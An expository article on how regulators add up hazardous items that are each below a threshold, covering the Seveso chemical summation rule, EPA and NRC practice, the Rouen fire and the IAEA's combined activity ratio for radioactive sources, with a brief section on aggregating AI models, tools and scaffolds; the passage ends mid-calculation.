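# Aggregation and summation rules for items that are each below a hazard threshold

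## Thresholds, tiers and sums of fractions

Many safety laws set a threshold quantity for a dangerous material, and anyone who holds at least that much must follow stricter rules. A summation rule covers people who hold several items that are each below the threshold. It specifies how to add the items together and decide whether the total falls under the stricter rules. Regulators apply summation rules to chemical sites and radioactive sources, and a similar problem arises with AI systems that people assemble from several parts.

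Suppose a store holds ten drums, each containing a different toxic liquid with its own threshold, the quantity at which it enters a stricter tier of control. Every drum is at 90% of its threshold. For example, one holds 180 kilograms against a threshold of 200, and another holds 45 kilograms against a threshold of 50. An inspector who checks the drums one at a time finds none that reaches its threshold. The ten fractions add up to 9, but the inspector puts the store in the same tier as a store with only one of these drums.

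A tier is a level of hazard with its own set of required controls. Regulators use tiers because controls take money and staff time. *Categorization of Radioactive Sources*, a 2005 safety guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sorts sources into five categories so that the people and money used for protection match the degree of risk. The drawback of tiers is that the controls change abruptly at each threshold. An item at 99% of the threshold is hardly safer than one at 101%, but only the second requires the stricter controls. The IAEA concedes that the lines between its categories rest largely on judgement. For a single item just below the threshold, this matters little, since the regulator misjudges the hazard by a percent or two. With ten such items, each judged separately, the error can be nearly tenfold, because together they hold almost ten times the threshold amount.

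### The general formula

Write q₁ for the quantity of the first item and Q₁ for that item's own threshold, q₂ and Q₂ for the second item, and so on up to n items. The store counts as having crossed the threshold if

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … + qₙ/Qₙ ≥ 1

For the ten drums, the left-hand side is 10 × 0.9 = 9. The inspector who checks each drum separately is in effect testing only the largest fraction, and with n items the total can approach n while every fraction is still below 1.

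The formula is called the "summation rule" in European chemical law, the "sum of fractions" in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Appendix A to Part 37*, and the "unity rule" by North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS). North Carolina's version applies only when the total exceeds 1, while the European and NRC versions also apply when it equals 1, a difference that will rarely matter.

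Adding raw quantities of different substances doesn't give a useful total, because a tonne of chlorine, for example, is far more dangerous than a tonne of methanol. The thresholds already reflect this difference. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as the Seveso directive, sets its lower-tier threshold at 10 tonnes for chlorine and 500 tonnes for methanol, so one tonne of chlorine counts as much as fifty of methanol. Dividing each quantity by its threshold expresses it as a fraction of the amount that regulators have judged to be enough for stricter control, and these fractions can be added. Four tonnes of chlorine come to 0.4 and 300 tonnes of methanol come to 0.6, so a site with both has a total of exactly 1.

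A regime with more than one tier needs a separate sum for each, because each tier has its own thresholds. The upper-tier thresholds are 25 tonnes for chlorine and 5,000 tonnes for methanol, so the same site's upper-tier sum is 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.22. The site belongs in the lower tier and is well below the upper one.

Adding fractions of thresholds makes sense only if the thresholds are based on comparable harms. If regulators set one chemical's threshold by the risk of killing people nearby and another's by the risk of killing fish, the two fractions would measure different things and their sum would have no clear meaning. The Seveso directive and the IAEA both partly avoid this problem. The directive keeps separate sums for health, physical and environmental hazards, and the IAEA divides each source's activity by an activity that could cause severe injury.

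Lowering the thresholds would be a poor substitute for adding fractions. If a store holds ten drums, each at 10% of its threshold, the fractions add up to 1. To cover that store without adding, a regulator would have to cut every threshold to a tenth, which would also apply the stricter controls to everyone who keeps a single drum of that size.

### A regime that does not add unlike items

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a Risk Management Program for sites where an accident could release dangerous chemicals, and it compares each chemical with its own threshold. EPA's *Determining thresholds for different chemicals in interconnected vessels* considers two connected tanks, one with 6,000 pounds of butane and the other with 6,000 pounds of propane. Each gas has a threshold of 10,000 pounds. The EPA treats the connected tanks as a single process, but the program does not cover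 them because neither gas exceeds its own threshold. A sum-of-fractions rule would cover them, because 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is more than 1.

The answer changes if the operator mixes the two gases. The mixture meets the criteria for the National Fire Protection Association's top flammability rating, so its whole weight of 12,000 pounds counts as one regulated substance and exceeds the threshold. The same gases in the same amounts can therefore fall inside or outside the program depending on whether they share a tank, even though two connected tanks of flammable gas do not seem much safer than one tank of both.

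According to EPA's *Are different substances aggregated for threshold determinations?*, one toxic substance is "never aggregated" with a different one, so a store like the one with ten drums would fall outside the program altogether. The operator of a process below the threshold is still subject to the general duty clause of the Clean Air Act, a broad obligation to prevent and limit accidental releases. This is weaker protection than a tier because it comes without the program's specific requirements.

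### Four choices in every rule

Whoever writes a summation rule has to define the unit, the boundary, the floor, and what happens when the sum reaches 1, because the formula does not specify them.

Chemical regulators measure q and Q by mass, in tonnes or pounds. Radiation regulators use activity, the number of atoms that decay each second, and the NRC requires terabecquerels (trillions of decays per second) in both the numerator and the denominator. Whatever is measured has to rise with the danger, and an inspector has to be able to measure it. No single measure captures the whole danger, since two sources of equal activity may differ in their shielding or in how easily the material would scatter. The IAEA therefore lets regulators adjust a category after calculating it. A rule also has to specify when the quantity is counted. Under the Seveso directive, an operator counts the largest quantity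 likely to be on the site at any one time, so a plant that uses up a delivery each week does not have to add up a year of deliveries.

The boundary in an aggregation rule determines which items count together, and it often matters more than anything else in the rule. Suppose that a company keeps drums of one regulated chemical in several storage areas, far enough apart that an accident in one could not affect the others. EPA explains that under the Risk Management Program, the company does not add the areas together. Vessels belong to one process only if a single event could release the contents of both, including an outside event that strikes both. Federal emergency planning rules, by contrast, require a facility to total each extremely hazardous substance "regardless of location, number of containers, or method of storage" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). The company may therefore be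 over the threshold in one rule and under the threshold in the other.

A boundary around the whole facility is easy to locate, but it groups drums that could never be part of the same accident. A boundary around each process avoids this, but the owner has to judge which vessels could be in one accident and has an obvious interest in the answer. EPA's *Aggregating a substance located in multiple processes* asks owners to make a "reasonable determination" and to be able to document it.

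A floor is a quantity so small that the rule leaves it out of the sum. Without one, an operator would have to list every bottle of cleaning fluid. The Seveso directive lets operators ignore a substance at or below 2% of its threshold if it is located where it could not start a major accident elsewhere on the site. This limits how much of any one substance can be left out, though fifty substances at exactly 2% would still add up to a full threshold. The US emergency planning rules instead leave out a substance that makes up 1% or less of a mixture. The amount left out under this rule grows with the size of the mixture, so a 1,000-tonne mixture could contain 10 tonnes of a substance that is not counted.

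The NRC's security requirements apply automatically once the sum of fractions at a location reaches 1.0. The IAEA's guide leaves aggregation optional, saying only that a regulator "may wish to" add up sources that are close together. Where a rule has tiers, the sum determines how much the operator must do. Under the Seveso directive, for instance, an upper-tier operator must produce a safety report in addition to the duties shared by all covered sites. Regulators in these regimes use the sum only to pick a tier, and a total of 9 does not mean that a store is nine times as dangerous as one with a total of 1.

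### Splitting

Splitting means dividing a stock, a purchase or a project so that no counted part reaches the threshold. A sum of fractions counters the crudest version, in which an operator replaces one large stock with smaller stocks of several chemicals, but it does not counter splitting across the boundary within which the fractions are added.

Splitting a quantity to stay below a threshold is most useful for getting around the law when the rule's boundary follows paperwork and the parts can be recombined afterwards. Suppose an operator has 12,000 pounds of a flammable gas with a threshold of 10,000 pounds, and moves half of it so far away that no single event could release both halves. The operator no longer falls under the Risk Management Program, but the worst possible accident is also half as large, so lighter controls seem fair. The NRC, however, applies the sum of fractions to each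 import or export shipment, so an exporter with radioactive sources that add up to 1.2 can send two shipments of 0.6 and stay below the limit with both. A thief would find less in either shipment, which is some benefit, but the buyer still ends up with 1.2. Only a different rule, one that counts all the sources on the buyer's premises together, would cover that total.

### Additive items and interaction

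The formula assumes that the items are additive, meaning that their joint effect equals what the sum of their threshold fractions predicts. For example, half a threshold of one item plus half a threshold of another is as dangerous as a full threshold of either, and so is a quarter of one plus three quarters of the other. On a graph of q₁ against q₂, the mixtures whose fractions sum to 1 form a straight line from Q₁ to Q₂, and the rule treats every point on that line as equally hazardous.

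Additivity does not require harm to rise in proportion to quantity. A chemical could be harmless up to 80% of its threshold and deadly soon after, and the rule would still work, as long as replacing a fraction of one item's threshold with the same fraction of another's leaves the harm unchanged.

Items interact when their joint effect is larger or smaller than the sum of fractions predicts. If they increase each other's hazard, a store can reach the dangerous level while its total is still below 1. If they reduce each other's hazard, a store with a total above 1 may be safer than its tier implies.

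Evidence on how often real items are additive is mixed, both for chemical mixtures and for fissile material. A summation rule can still be useful when items interact somewhat. Adding gives only a crude estimate of the danger from ten drums, but assessing each drum separately also relies on a guess, that the other nine add nothing to its danger.

### The question for AI

In AI, a model is a program, usually learned from data, that turns inputs into outputs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls models the engine of AI systems, which also contain other components. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) measures it in floating point operations, or FLOP. A tool is something a model can use, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A scaffold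 is software around a model that lets it plan, keep notes, call tools or run in several copies, and *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) places it between the model and the outside world. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards.

Most existing thresholds apply to one model at a time. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026). *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts such limits as a useful first screen but argues that they do not govern what happens after training, when people connect a model to tools, scaffolds and other models. This leaves open whether someone who combines several models, tools or scaffolds, each below the threshold, should have to meet the controls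 that apply above it.

The sum of fractions is hard to apply here because it needs a quantity and a threshold for every item. Training compute provides both for a model, but there is no agreed figure for how much of a threshold a web browser uses up. Capability thresholds are closer to the harm, but they are a doubtful basis for converting different items to a common scale. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites a count by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found capability thresholds in 9 of 12 published safety policies, and it criticises the companies for setting them ad hoc and with little justification. Even with better thresholds, researchers would still have to find out whether capabilities add. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people might lose control of advanced AI, expressly excludes the composition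 of capabilities from its scope.

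## The Seveso summation rule for chemical sites

The Seveso directive is the EU's law on preventing major chemical accidents. *Seveso, 50 years on* (Magenta, 2026) describes how it was named after an Italian town that suffered a chemical disaster in July 1976, and how the European Community adopted the first version in 1982. The current version is *Directive 2012/18/EU* (European Parliament and Council, 2012). It applied to 11,059 sites in 2022, about 43% of them in the upper tier, according to the *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (European Commission, 2025).

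Operators in both tiers must notify the authorities of their dangerous substances and write a policy for preventing major accidents. Anyone can look up what a site does, which hazardous substances it holds and when inspectors last visited. An upper-tier operator must also write a safety report describing the major accidents possible on the site and either their probability or the conditions under which they would occur. The authorities use the operator's information to draw up an emergency plan for the surrounding area, which they must test at least every three years. People who live nearby receive safety instructions without having to ask. Inspectors visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years, unless the country bases its schedule on a systematic appraisal of each site's hazards.

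### Note 4 of Annex I

Annex I of the directive contains two lists of thresholds. The first gives a lower-tier and an upper-tier threshold for each hazard category. For category H2, which includes many substances that are toxic to inhale, these are 50 and 200 tonnes. The second list has 48 entries for named substances, each with its own thresholds. If a substance is covered by both lists, as chlorine is through H2 and its own entry, the thresholds in the second list apply, with a few exceptions.

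The summation rule, in Note 4 of the annex, applies when no single substance on the site reaches its threshold for the tier in question. If the fractions still add up to 1 or more, the site belongs in that tier. *COMAH 2015*, a guide to the British version of the rules (Mallafrè Garcia, Fraser and Wilday, 2015), applies the upper-tier thresholds first and the lower-tier ones only if the first total is below 1.

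This order matters because a site that one substance alone places in the lower tier can be in the upper tier once the sum is calculated. A site with 20 tonnes of chlorine is between the lower threshold of 10 tonnes and the upper threshold of 25. If it also stores 40 tonnes of unnamed H2 substances, its upper-tier sum is 20/25 + 40/200 = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, so the operator has to write a safety report.

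For each tier, the operator does the calculation separately for health hazards, physical hazards such as fire and explosion, and environmental hazards. A total of 1 or more in any of these sums brings the site into the tier, but the operator never adds the three totals together. A substance with several kinds of hazard counts towards several sums. Chlorine, for example, is toxic to both people and aquatic life, so it counts towards the health and environmental sums. If an unnamed substance falls into two categories within the same sum, the operator uses the lower threshold. In an example from Mallafrè Garcia and colleagues, a substance that is both a flammable liquid (lower-tier threshold 5,000 tonnes) and self-reactive (50 tonnes) counts against the 50-tonne threshold.

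Keeping the sums separate makes sense if different hazards lead to different accidents. It makes less sense for a fire, which can send toxic smoke over a town while the firefighters' water washes other chemicals into a river.

Note 4 excludes the three categories in Section O of the annex from all the sums. These categories cover substances that react dangerously with water, for instance by giving off toxic or flammable gas. A store could hold 90 tonnes of a substance in category O1 and 90 tonnes of another in O2, where one flood could reach both. Each category has a lower-tier threshold of 100 tonnes, so the store would remain outside the directive unless the substances also had health, physical or environmental classifications.

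### Two worked examples

The Seveso Expert Group's *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018) contains answers from national authorities and the European Commission on many practical cases. The answers are not legally binding, but they are meant to make member states apply the rule in the same way.

One question concerns a company with 4 tonnes of ethylene oxide and 4 tonnes of propylene oxide. Both are named substances with a lower-tier threshold of 5 tonnes, so neither reaches its threshold. The company might hope that the summation rule is only for the general categories and that named substances stand alone. The expert group rejects that reading. Both substances are toxic, so they go into the health sum with their own thresholds:

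4/5 + 4/5 = 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6

The site is therefore in the lower tier. It is far from the upper tier, where both thresholds are 50 tonnes and the sum is 0.16.

Another question asks which thresholds to use when a site holds a mixture of named and unnamed substances. Suppose that it has 6 tonnes of chlorine, 25 tonnes of unnamed substances in the class Acute Toxic 2 (part of H2), and 20 tonnes of unnamed substances in category E1, which are very toxic to aquatic life and have a lower-tier threshold of 100 tonnes. Suppose also that each unnamed substance has only one kind of hazard. The expert group's method gives

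health: 6/10 + 25/50 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1

environment: 6/10 + 20/100 = 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8

The health sum brings the site into the lower tier. If the operator removed 10 tonnes of the toxic substances, the health sum would fall to 0.9 and the directive would no longer cover the site, even though it would still be close to the threshold for two kinds of hazard.

In the environmental sum, six tonnes of chlorine count as 0.6, while six tonnes of an unnamed E1 substance would count as 0.06. This is because the expert group uses chlorine's own threshold of 10 tonnes in both sums, although that figure presumably reflects the gas's danger to people. With the general E1 threshold, the environmental sum would be 0.26. The choice does not affect the result in this case, but it means that the environmental sum partly measures a health hazard, even though separate sums are supposed to prevent such mixing.

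### Small and temporary stocks

Note 3 of the annex sets the 2% floor, which lets an operator ignore small isolated quantities. For chlorine in the lower-tier sum, 2% is 200 kilograms, so the operator can leave out a 200-kilogram cylinder in an isolated shed. The operator cannot leave out a small quantity of explosive next to a tank of flammable gas, because the explosive could start a major accident elsewhere on the site.

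Fifty isolated substances, each at exactly 2% of its lower-tier threshold, would put a site in the lower tier if they all counted towards the same sum. The operator can ignore all of them, so the official total is 0 instead of 1.

The same could happen with a single substance. The expert group allows an operator to apply the 2% floor to one location even if there is more of the same substance elsewhere on the site. The floor therefore applies to each isolated store separately. On a literal reading, an operator could leave out fifty isolated sheds with 200 kilograms of chlorine each, although together they hold the full 10-tonne threshold quantity.

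It is reasonable not to add up stores that really are isolated, because an accident in one cannot spread to the others and involve the combined quantity. But the condition in Note 3 covers only whether a small store could start an accident elsewhere, not whether a single outside event, such as an earthquake or a flood, could break open all fifty. The EPA's test for American sites does cover such events. The European Commission names floods, storms and earthquakes as growing causes of chemical accidents, so the gap is more serious than it may have seemed when the floor was introduced.

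A substance with two kinds of hazard can be above the floor for one and below it for the other. For example, one tonne of a substance classified in both H1 (threshold 5 tonnes) and E1 (threshold 100 tonnes) is at 20% of the first threshold and 1% of the second. If the substance is isolated, the expert group would count it in the health sum but not the environmental one.

The floor affects only whether a site is in scope. If a site has to produce a safety report, the report must cover the small isolated quantities too. The operator may not need to analyse them in detail, but has to mention them and explain why they do not present a major-accident hazard. A lower-tier operator doesn't write a safety report, so this safeguard covers the fifty sheds only if something else on the site puts the site in the upper tier.

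The rule is stricter about time than about small quantities, because it has no exemption for short periods. A site that exceeds a threshold for less than six months can still fall under the directive. The expert group also considered a warehouse holding 20 tonnes of H1 substances, where the operator claimed that 16 tonnes were in transit and so exempt. Twenty tonnes is the upper-tier threshold, while the remaining 4 tonnes would be below the lower-tier threshold. The group answered that all 20 tonnes count, because a warehouse exists to store things.

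Operators can, however, treat one substance as several when they keep it under different conditions. The expert group gives the example of a site with 5,000 tonnes of o-xylene, a flammable liquid, at normal temperature, 10 tonnes under raised pressure and temperature, and 5 tonnes above its boiling point. The lower-tier thresholds for these conditions are 5,000, 50 and 10 tonnes, and the upper-tier thresholds are 50,000, 200 and 50 tonnes. The upper-tier sum is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.25, so the site stays in the lower tier. If the 5 tonnes above boiling point meant that the operator had to apply the strictest threshold to the entire stock, the total would be about a hundred times the upper-tier limit.

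### How the rule developed

The 1982 directive grew out of accidents at chemical plants, and its coverage of warehouses was limited. In November 1986 a warehouse of the Swiss company Sandoz burned near Basel, and firefighting water carried pesticides into the Rhine. The Community extended the directive's rules on storage in 1988. A summation rule matters most at sites like warehouses, which may hold small amounts of hundreds of products.

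The second version of the directive, Seveso II (1996), contained a sum of fractions that, unlike today's rule, added toxic substances and substances dangerous to the environment together. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2001)624* (2001) proposed separating them because the hazards were dissimilar and a joint sum would lead to an "unreasonable increase" in the number of sites under the directive.

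The second reason was that separate sums would let the Commission lower the thresholds for environmentally dangerous substances, as it wanted to do in the same proposal, without bringing as many sites into scope. Expert groups had found that fairly small spills of these substances often did severe damage. For the most toxic group, the lower-tier threshold would fall from 200 to 100 tonnes, so a site with 90 tonnes would go from a fraction of 0.45 to 0.9. In a joint sum, a toxic chemical at a tenth of its threshold would then be enough to bring that site into scope. The EU adopted the change in 2003, and the separation has remained in the law since. The Commission openly acknowledged that the separation was partly a scientific judgement and partly a way of limiting the workload.

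The 2001 proposal also responded to an explosion at a fireworks company in Enschede in the Netherlands, which killed 22 people and injured almost 1,000 in May 2000. The company had a licence for a large amount of fireworks, but one could argue that the directive did not cover it, partly because the text did not make clear whether to count the gross weight of the fireworks or only the explosive inside. The summation rule works only if everyone measures q the same way. The present annex specifies the explosive content where the operator knows it and the weight of the whole article where it is unknown.

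The Commission rewrote the summation rule in the same proposal because it had caused "many questions and misunderstandings", but in 2015 Mallafrè Garcia and colleagues reported that people in industry still found the calculations confusing. Operators have to know the hazard classification of everything they hold, including mixtures for which there may be no test data. Classifications also change, so a site's sum can cross 1 even if its stock stays the same. When the present directive brought in a new classification system, Mallafrè Garcia and colleagues expected little change in the total number of British sites but a larger number of individual sites moving in or out of its scope.

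### The site boundary and the Rouen fire

The Seveso sum covers one establishment, meaning the whole area under one operator's control where dangerous substances are present, including related infrastructure. This boundary is wider than the EPA's in that it includes stocks that could never be part of the same accident, but narrower in that it excludes a neighbouring operator's stock, even if that stock is a few metres away.

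The boundary of an establishment is not always clear. After a dam burst at Baia Mare in Romania in 2000 and spilled cyanide into the Tisza river, the European Commission noted that a pond for mining waste could be miles from the mine it served. Lawyers could argue that the pond was part of the mine or that it was a separate site, and an exemption might apply either way. The Commission responded by narrowing the exemptions so that the directive would cover such ponds in both cases.

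At about 2:40 in the morning on 26 September 2019, a fire broke out in the French city of Rouen where the storage areas of two operators met. One was Lubrizol, which makes additives for lubricants, and the other was NL Logistique, a warehouse company in the Normandie Logistique group. The fire spread over more than three hectares and sent a large plume of smoke across the region, but nobody died. In their official inquiry, *L’incendie « Lubrizol / NL Logistique » du 26 septembre 2019 à Rouen*, Chevet, Homobono and colleagues (2020) could not establish which side of the boundary the fire started on.

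Lubrizol's plant had been in the upper tier since 2009 because of the summation rule. According to the inquiry, it qualified when its activities involving substances toxic to aquatic life were added together. The plant had not increased its capacity or changed its processes.

NL Logistique's warehouse next door was outside the Seveso directive. French law regulates sites according to how dangerous they are, under three regimes that run from declaration, the lightest, through registration to authorisation, the strictest. The warehouse's volume put it under registration, but the company had never told the authorities when changes in the law moved it out of the declaration regime, so they kept supervising it under the lightest rules. It had smoke detectors but no sprinklers and no water reserve for firefighting, and nobody was there at night.

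Normandie Logistique's president, Sylvain Schmitt, told members of parliament at a hearing that its warehouse held about 8,000 tonnes of goods, including 4,157 tonnes belonging to Lubrizol, and that the fire destroyed 1,691 tonnes of Lubrizol's goods (Assemblée nationale, *Mission d’information sur l’incendie d’un site industriel à Rouen*, 2019). Lubrizol therefore had products on both sites, but only those on its own site counted towards its total.

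The evidence that a sum across both sites would have prevented the disaster is weak. Lubrizol was already in the upper tier, so adding the warehouse's stock could not have moved it any higher. The warehouse would have become part of an upper-tier site, with a safety report and frequent inspections. According to Schmitt, though, its goods were combustible rather than flammable or toxic. If that is right, they would have added little or nothing to a Seveso sum, because the annex set no threshold for combustible liquids of this kind. Chevet and colleagues found that almost everyone had considered a fire in such liquids to be a minor risk.

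The upper tier did not protect Lubrizol's own side very well either. Inspectors had visited the plant more than thirty times between 2013 and 2019, but the inquiry still found too little fire detection where the fire began. It also found too little provision for containing burning liquids, which ran out of plastic containers as the containers failed in the heat. The plant's hazard study, it found, contained little or nothing about the possibility of fire spreading between storage areas.

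The case shows how much the boundary depends on ownership. Lubrizol had negotiated to buy the warehouse and agreed a price with its owner in 2017, but then suspended its purchases. If the sale had gone through, the same buildings would have become part of the Seveso site. Schmitt said that the companies also considered a lease, but the warehouse would have lost the exemptions it had as an old site. The rules for old buildings gave the warehouse's owner a reason to keep the two sites legally separate.

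### Domino effects

A domino effect is an accident at one site that sets off an accident at a neighbouring site and makes the overall consequences worse. Article 9 of the directive covers domino effects separately from the summation rule. The authorities must identify groups of Seveso sites where proximity and the substances present could increase the risk or consequences of a major accident. The operators in such a group must exchange information and account for the overall hazard in their safety plans. They must also cooperate in informing the public and neighbouring sites that the directive does not cover.

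Article 9 does not add neighbours' stocks together, and no site changes tier because of it. Two adjoining companies at 0.9 each remain outside the directive, and they do not form a domino group either, because the article applies only to sites already in scope. In Rouen, the warehouse stood between two Seveso sites, Lubrizol and the waste company Triadis. The authorities could treat those two as a group, but the warehouse could only receive information.

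French planners had foreseen part of the danger. Schmitt told the hearing that an official risk plan had placed his warehouse in a zone that an accident at Lubrizol could destroy, and that the damage matched the map. The plan covered the danger that the Seveso site posed to its neighbour. A neighbour's fire can also spread to the Seveso site, and the regional authority concentrated its checks on this risk after the accident.

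Between 2020 and 2022, inspectors in Normandy found 225 regulated sites within 100 metres of the region's 103 Seveso sites, according to DREAL Normandie's *Communication entre voisins* (2023). Twenty-one came under the declaration regime and had to put their paperwork in order, and some had not known that the regime applied to them. Another site was under the wrong regime, as the Rouen warehouse had been. Inspectors found goods piled along boundary fences and had one tank of liquefied gas moved away from the Seveso stocks beside it. They issued eight formal notices over problems such as missing fire detection. One Seveso operator had extended its site into a neighbouring building without permission.

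Some of the dangers did not come under industrial safety law. One neighbour was a parking area for tanker lorries, which could contain hazardous materials on any given night. DREAL Normandie could only invite the Seveso operators to take such neighbours into account and stay in touch with them. Counting everything within 100 metres would cover the lorries, but an operator's upper-tier status could then depend on which lorries parked next door, which it could not control. This is probably the best argument for drawing the boundary around what the operator controls, with a separate duty to consider neighbouring hazards.

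### How much difference the sum makes

Nobody appears to have published a count of the sites that the directive covers only because of the summation rule. The European Commission's 2025 report includes them in its total of 11,059 without listing them separately. Lubrizol's plant is one documented case. The Commission's worry in 2001 about an unreasonable increase suggests that it expected a large effect, at least for a joint sum with lower thresholds. National authorities could work out the number, since operators must notify them of the quantities on site.

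It is harder to find out how many operators keep their stocks just under a threshold or a total of 1. A cluster of sites with totals of 0.95 would be good evidence, but the directive does not require these sites to notify anyone. The warehouse that claimed 16 of its 20 tonnes were in transit suggests that some operators look for ways to avoid the rules, although the expert group presents it only as an example. The Normandy inspections suggest that some operators simply do not know which rules apply to them.

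A little evidence suggests that the tiers separate more dangerous sites from less dangerous ones. Most of the accidents published for 2019 to 2022 happened at upper-tier sites, which are a minority of all sites. This is consistent with the thresholds working, but countries report an accident partly because of the quantity of the substance involved, so sites with large stocks are more likely to appear in the figures. The European Commission's *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025), a short summary of the findings, gives an average of under 22 major accidents a year. The full report lists 87 events over the four years, an average of just under 22 a year, but 24 of them were near misses and one was neither a near miss nor a major accident. The 62 events reported as major accidents average 15.5 a year.

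The 2025 report doesn't propose any change to Annex I. The Commission plans to improve compliance, simplify reporting and share lessons between countries, and it names batteries and hydrogen as new concerns, especially in warehouses. A January 2025 decision changed the reporting format for member states to put more emphasis on numerical data, and they will first use the new format in 2027. That would be a good time to ask how many sites the summation rule brings into scope, though the Commission has not said that it will.

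The EU's effort to simplify its environmental law has so far left the Seveso directive unchanged. The title of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists four directives to amend, and Seveso is not among them. AgenSIR's *Seveso disaster* reports that, on the fiftieth anniversary of the accident, the Commission cited the Rouen fire as a reason for continued oversight and promised to keep the rules "fit for purpose".

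## The IAEA's combined activity ratio for radioactive sources

A radioactive source is a piece of radioactive material used for its radiation, for example to treat a tumour or look for cracks in a weld. Activities in common use range from less than a millionth of a terabecquerel (TBq), in some lightning-prevention devices, to more than half a million TBq in a plant that sterilises goods. The IAEA compares sources by dividing each one's activity, A, by the D value of its radionuclide, the kind of radioactive atom it contains. The D value is the activity that could cause severe injury if the source were not under control. The agency's 2005 safety guide, RS-G-1.9, bases its five categories on this ratio.

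### How the IAEA derives a D value

D values began as a tool for emergency planners, who needed to know which lost or stolen sources were dangerous. For each radionuclide, the IAEA calculates two activities and takes the lower as D. The agency's *Dangerous quantities of radioactive material (D-values)* (2006) describes the method.

The first, D1, is for a source that stays intact. In one scenario someone carries it unshielded in a hand or pocket, and in another someone spends days or weeks in the same room as the source. The second, D2, is for material that has escaped. A fire or explosion might put it into the air, or someone might handle a leaking source and accidentally swallow some or get it on their skin. The IAEA also considers a source that ends up in the public water supply and a radioactive gas that fills a room.

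In each scenario, the IAEA works backwards from a dose to the activity that would deliver it. Doses are in grays, which measure the energy radiation deposits per kilogram of tissue. For a source in a pocket, the limit is 25 grays to the nearby tissue, enough to kill that tissue. A hand can lose some of its function even if tissue dies to a depth of only a millimetre or two. The limit for bone marrow is 1 gray, and other limits protect the lungs and thyroid.

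The IAEA first did the calculation using expert judgement and doses somewhat below those at which severe injuries begin. It later used statistical models, built from animal experiments and cases of human exposure, to find the dose that would injure 5% of the people who received it. The results agreed well enough that the IAEA kept its original values.

These values are meant to be realistic rather than as cautious as possible, because exaggerating the danger could waste money and alarm the public. A fetal dose of only 0.1 gray at a sensitive stage of pregnancy may measurably lower the child's intelligence. Protecting against this would have required D1 values about a tenth as large, but the IAEA excluded the effect because it expected such cases to be very rare. The IAEA also accepts that less than one D can be dangerous if someone deliberately swallows the material, so a ratio below 1 does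 not guarantee safety.

Caesium-137 has a D1 of 0.1 TBq and a D2 of 20 TBq, so its D value is 0.1 TBq. Its main danger comes from being near an intact source. Americium-241 has a D1 of 8 TBq and a D2 of 0.06 TBq, so its D value is 0.06 TBq. It emits alpha particles, which the outer skin stops but which can do severe damage inside the lungs.

Some sources become more dangerous as they age. Plutonium-241, for instance, has a D value of 3 TBq but decays into the more dangerous americium-241. The IAEA allows for this by using the most dangerous mixture that could form within ten years.

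### The five categories

| Category | A/D | Typical uses | Being close to the unshielded source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Sterilisation plants, large radiotherapy machines | Probably fatal within minutes to an hour |
| 2 | 10 to below 1,000 | Industrial radiography | Possibly fatal within hours to days |
| 3 | 1 to below 10 | High-activity industrial gauges | Possibly fatal within days to weeks, but unlikely to be |
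| 4 | 0.01 to below 1 | Bone density scanners, static eliminators | Permanent injury very unlikely |
| 5 | Below 0.01, but above the exempt amount | Some devices for chemical analysis | No permanent injury |

Only the boundary at 1 follows directly from the definition of D. The IAEA set the next boundary at 10 because ten times the D value could threaten a person's life fairly quickly. That left some very large sources in the same category as much smaller medical ones, so it added a boundary at 1,000. It based this boundary and the one at 0.01 on experience, professional judgement and lessons from accidents. The agency advises countries not to subdivide the categories, since this would suggest more precision than the system has.

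Category 3 covers a tenfold range of ratios, while Categories 2 and 4 each cover a hundredfold range. The number of identical sources needed to move up a category therefore depends heavily on the ratio of each source. Moving from Category 4 to Category 3 takes two sources with a ratio of 0.9 each, or a hundred with a ratio of 0.01 each.

### Adding sources that are kept together

To combine sources, the regulator totals the activity of each radionuclide, divides it by that radionuclide's D value, and adds the results:

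combined A/D = Σₙ (Σᵢ Aᵢ,ₙ) / Dₙ

Here Aᵢ,ₙ is the activity of source i of radionuclide n, and Dₙ is the D value of that radionuclide. The formula is a sum of fractions with D as the threshold. A Seveso site needs separate sums for its two tiers, but a set of sources needs only one, which the regulator compares with all four category boundaries.

Suppose a storeroom contains twelve caesium-137 sources of 0.09 TBq each. One source has a ratio of 0.09/0.1 = 0.9, which puts it in Category 4. For all twelve,

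12 × 0.09 = 1.08 TBq

1.08 / 0.1 = 10.8

The set is in Category 2, two categories above any of its members. By the IAEA's descriptions, one of these sources is very unlikely to injure anyone permanently, but spending hours or days close to the whole set without shielding could possibly be fatal.

With eleven sources, the total would be 9.9, which is in Category 3. A difference this small has little physical meaning, because the IAEA gives D values to only one significant figure. A calculated value of 0.11 TBq would appear in the table as 0.1, but dividing by 0.11 would give the twelve sources a ratio of 9.8 and leave them in Category 3. The rise from Category 4 to Category 3 is much less sensitive to rounding, since no plausible rounding would bring the total below 1.

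The same method works for a mixture of radionuclides. Three of the caesium sources have a combined ratio of 2.7. Two cobalt-60 sources of 0.024 TBq each, with a D value of 0.03 TBq, add 0.048/0.03 = 1.6. The total is 4.3, so the five sources together are in Category 3, although each is in Category 4 by itself.

Mixtures can also bring together different kinds of harm. Take 0.05 TBq of caesium-137 and 0.03 TBq of americium-241, each half its D value. The combined ratio is 1, which suggests that the pair is just dangerous enough for Category 3. But the caesium is mainly a hazard to someone near the intact source, and the americium to someone who breathes it in. With the separate values, the sums are

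intact: 0.05/0.1 + 0.03/8 ≈ 0.50

dispersed: 0.05/20 + 0.03/0.06 ≈ 0.50

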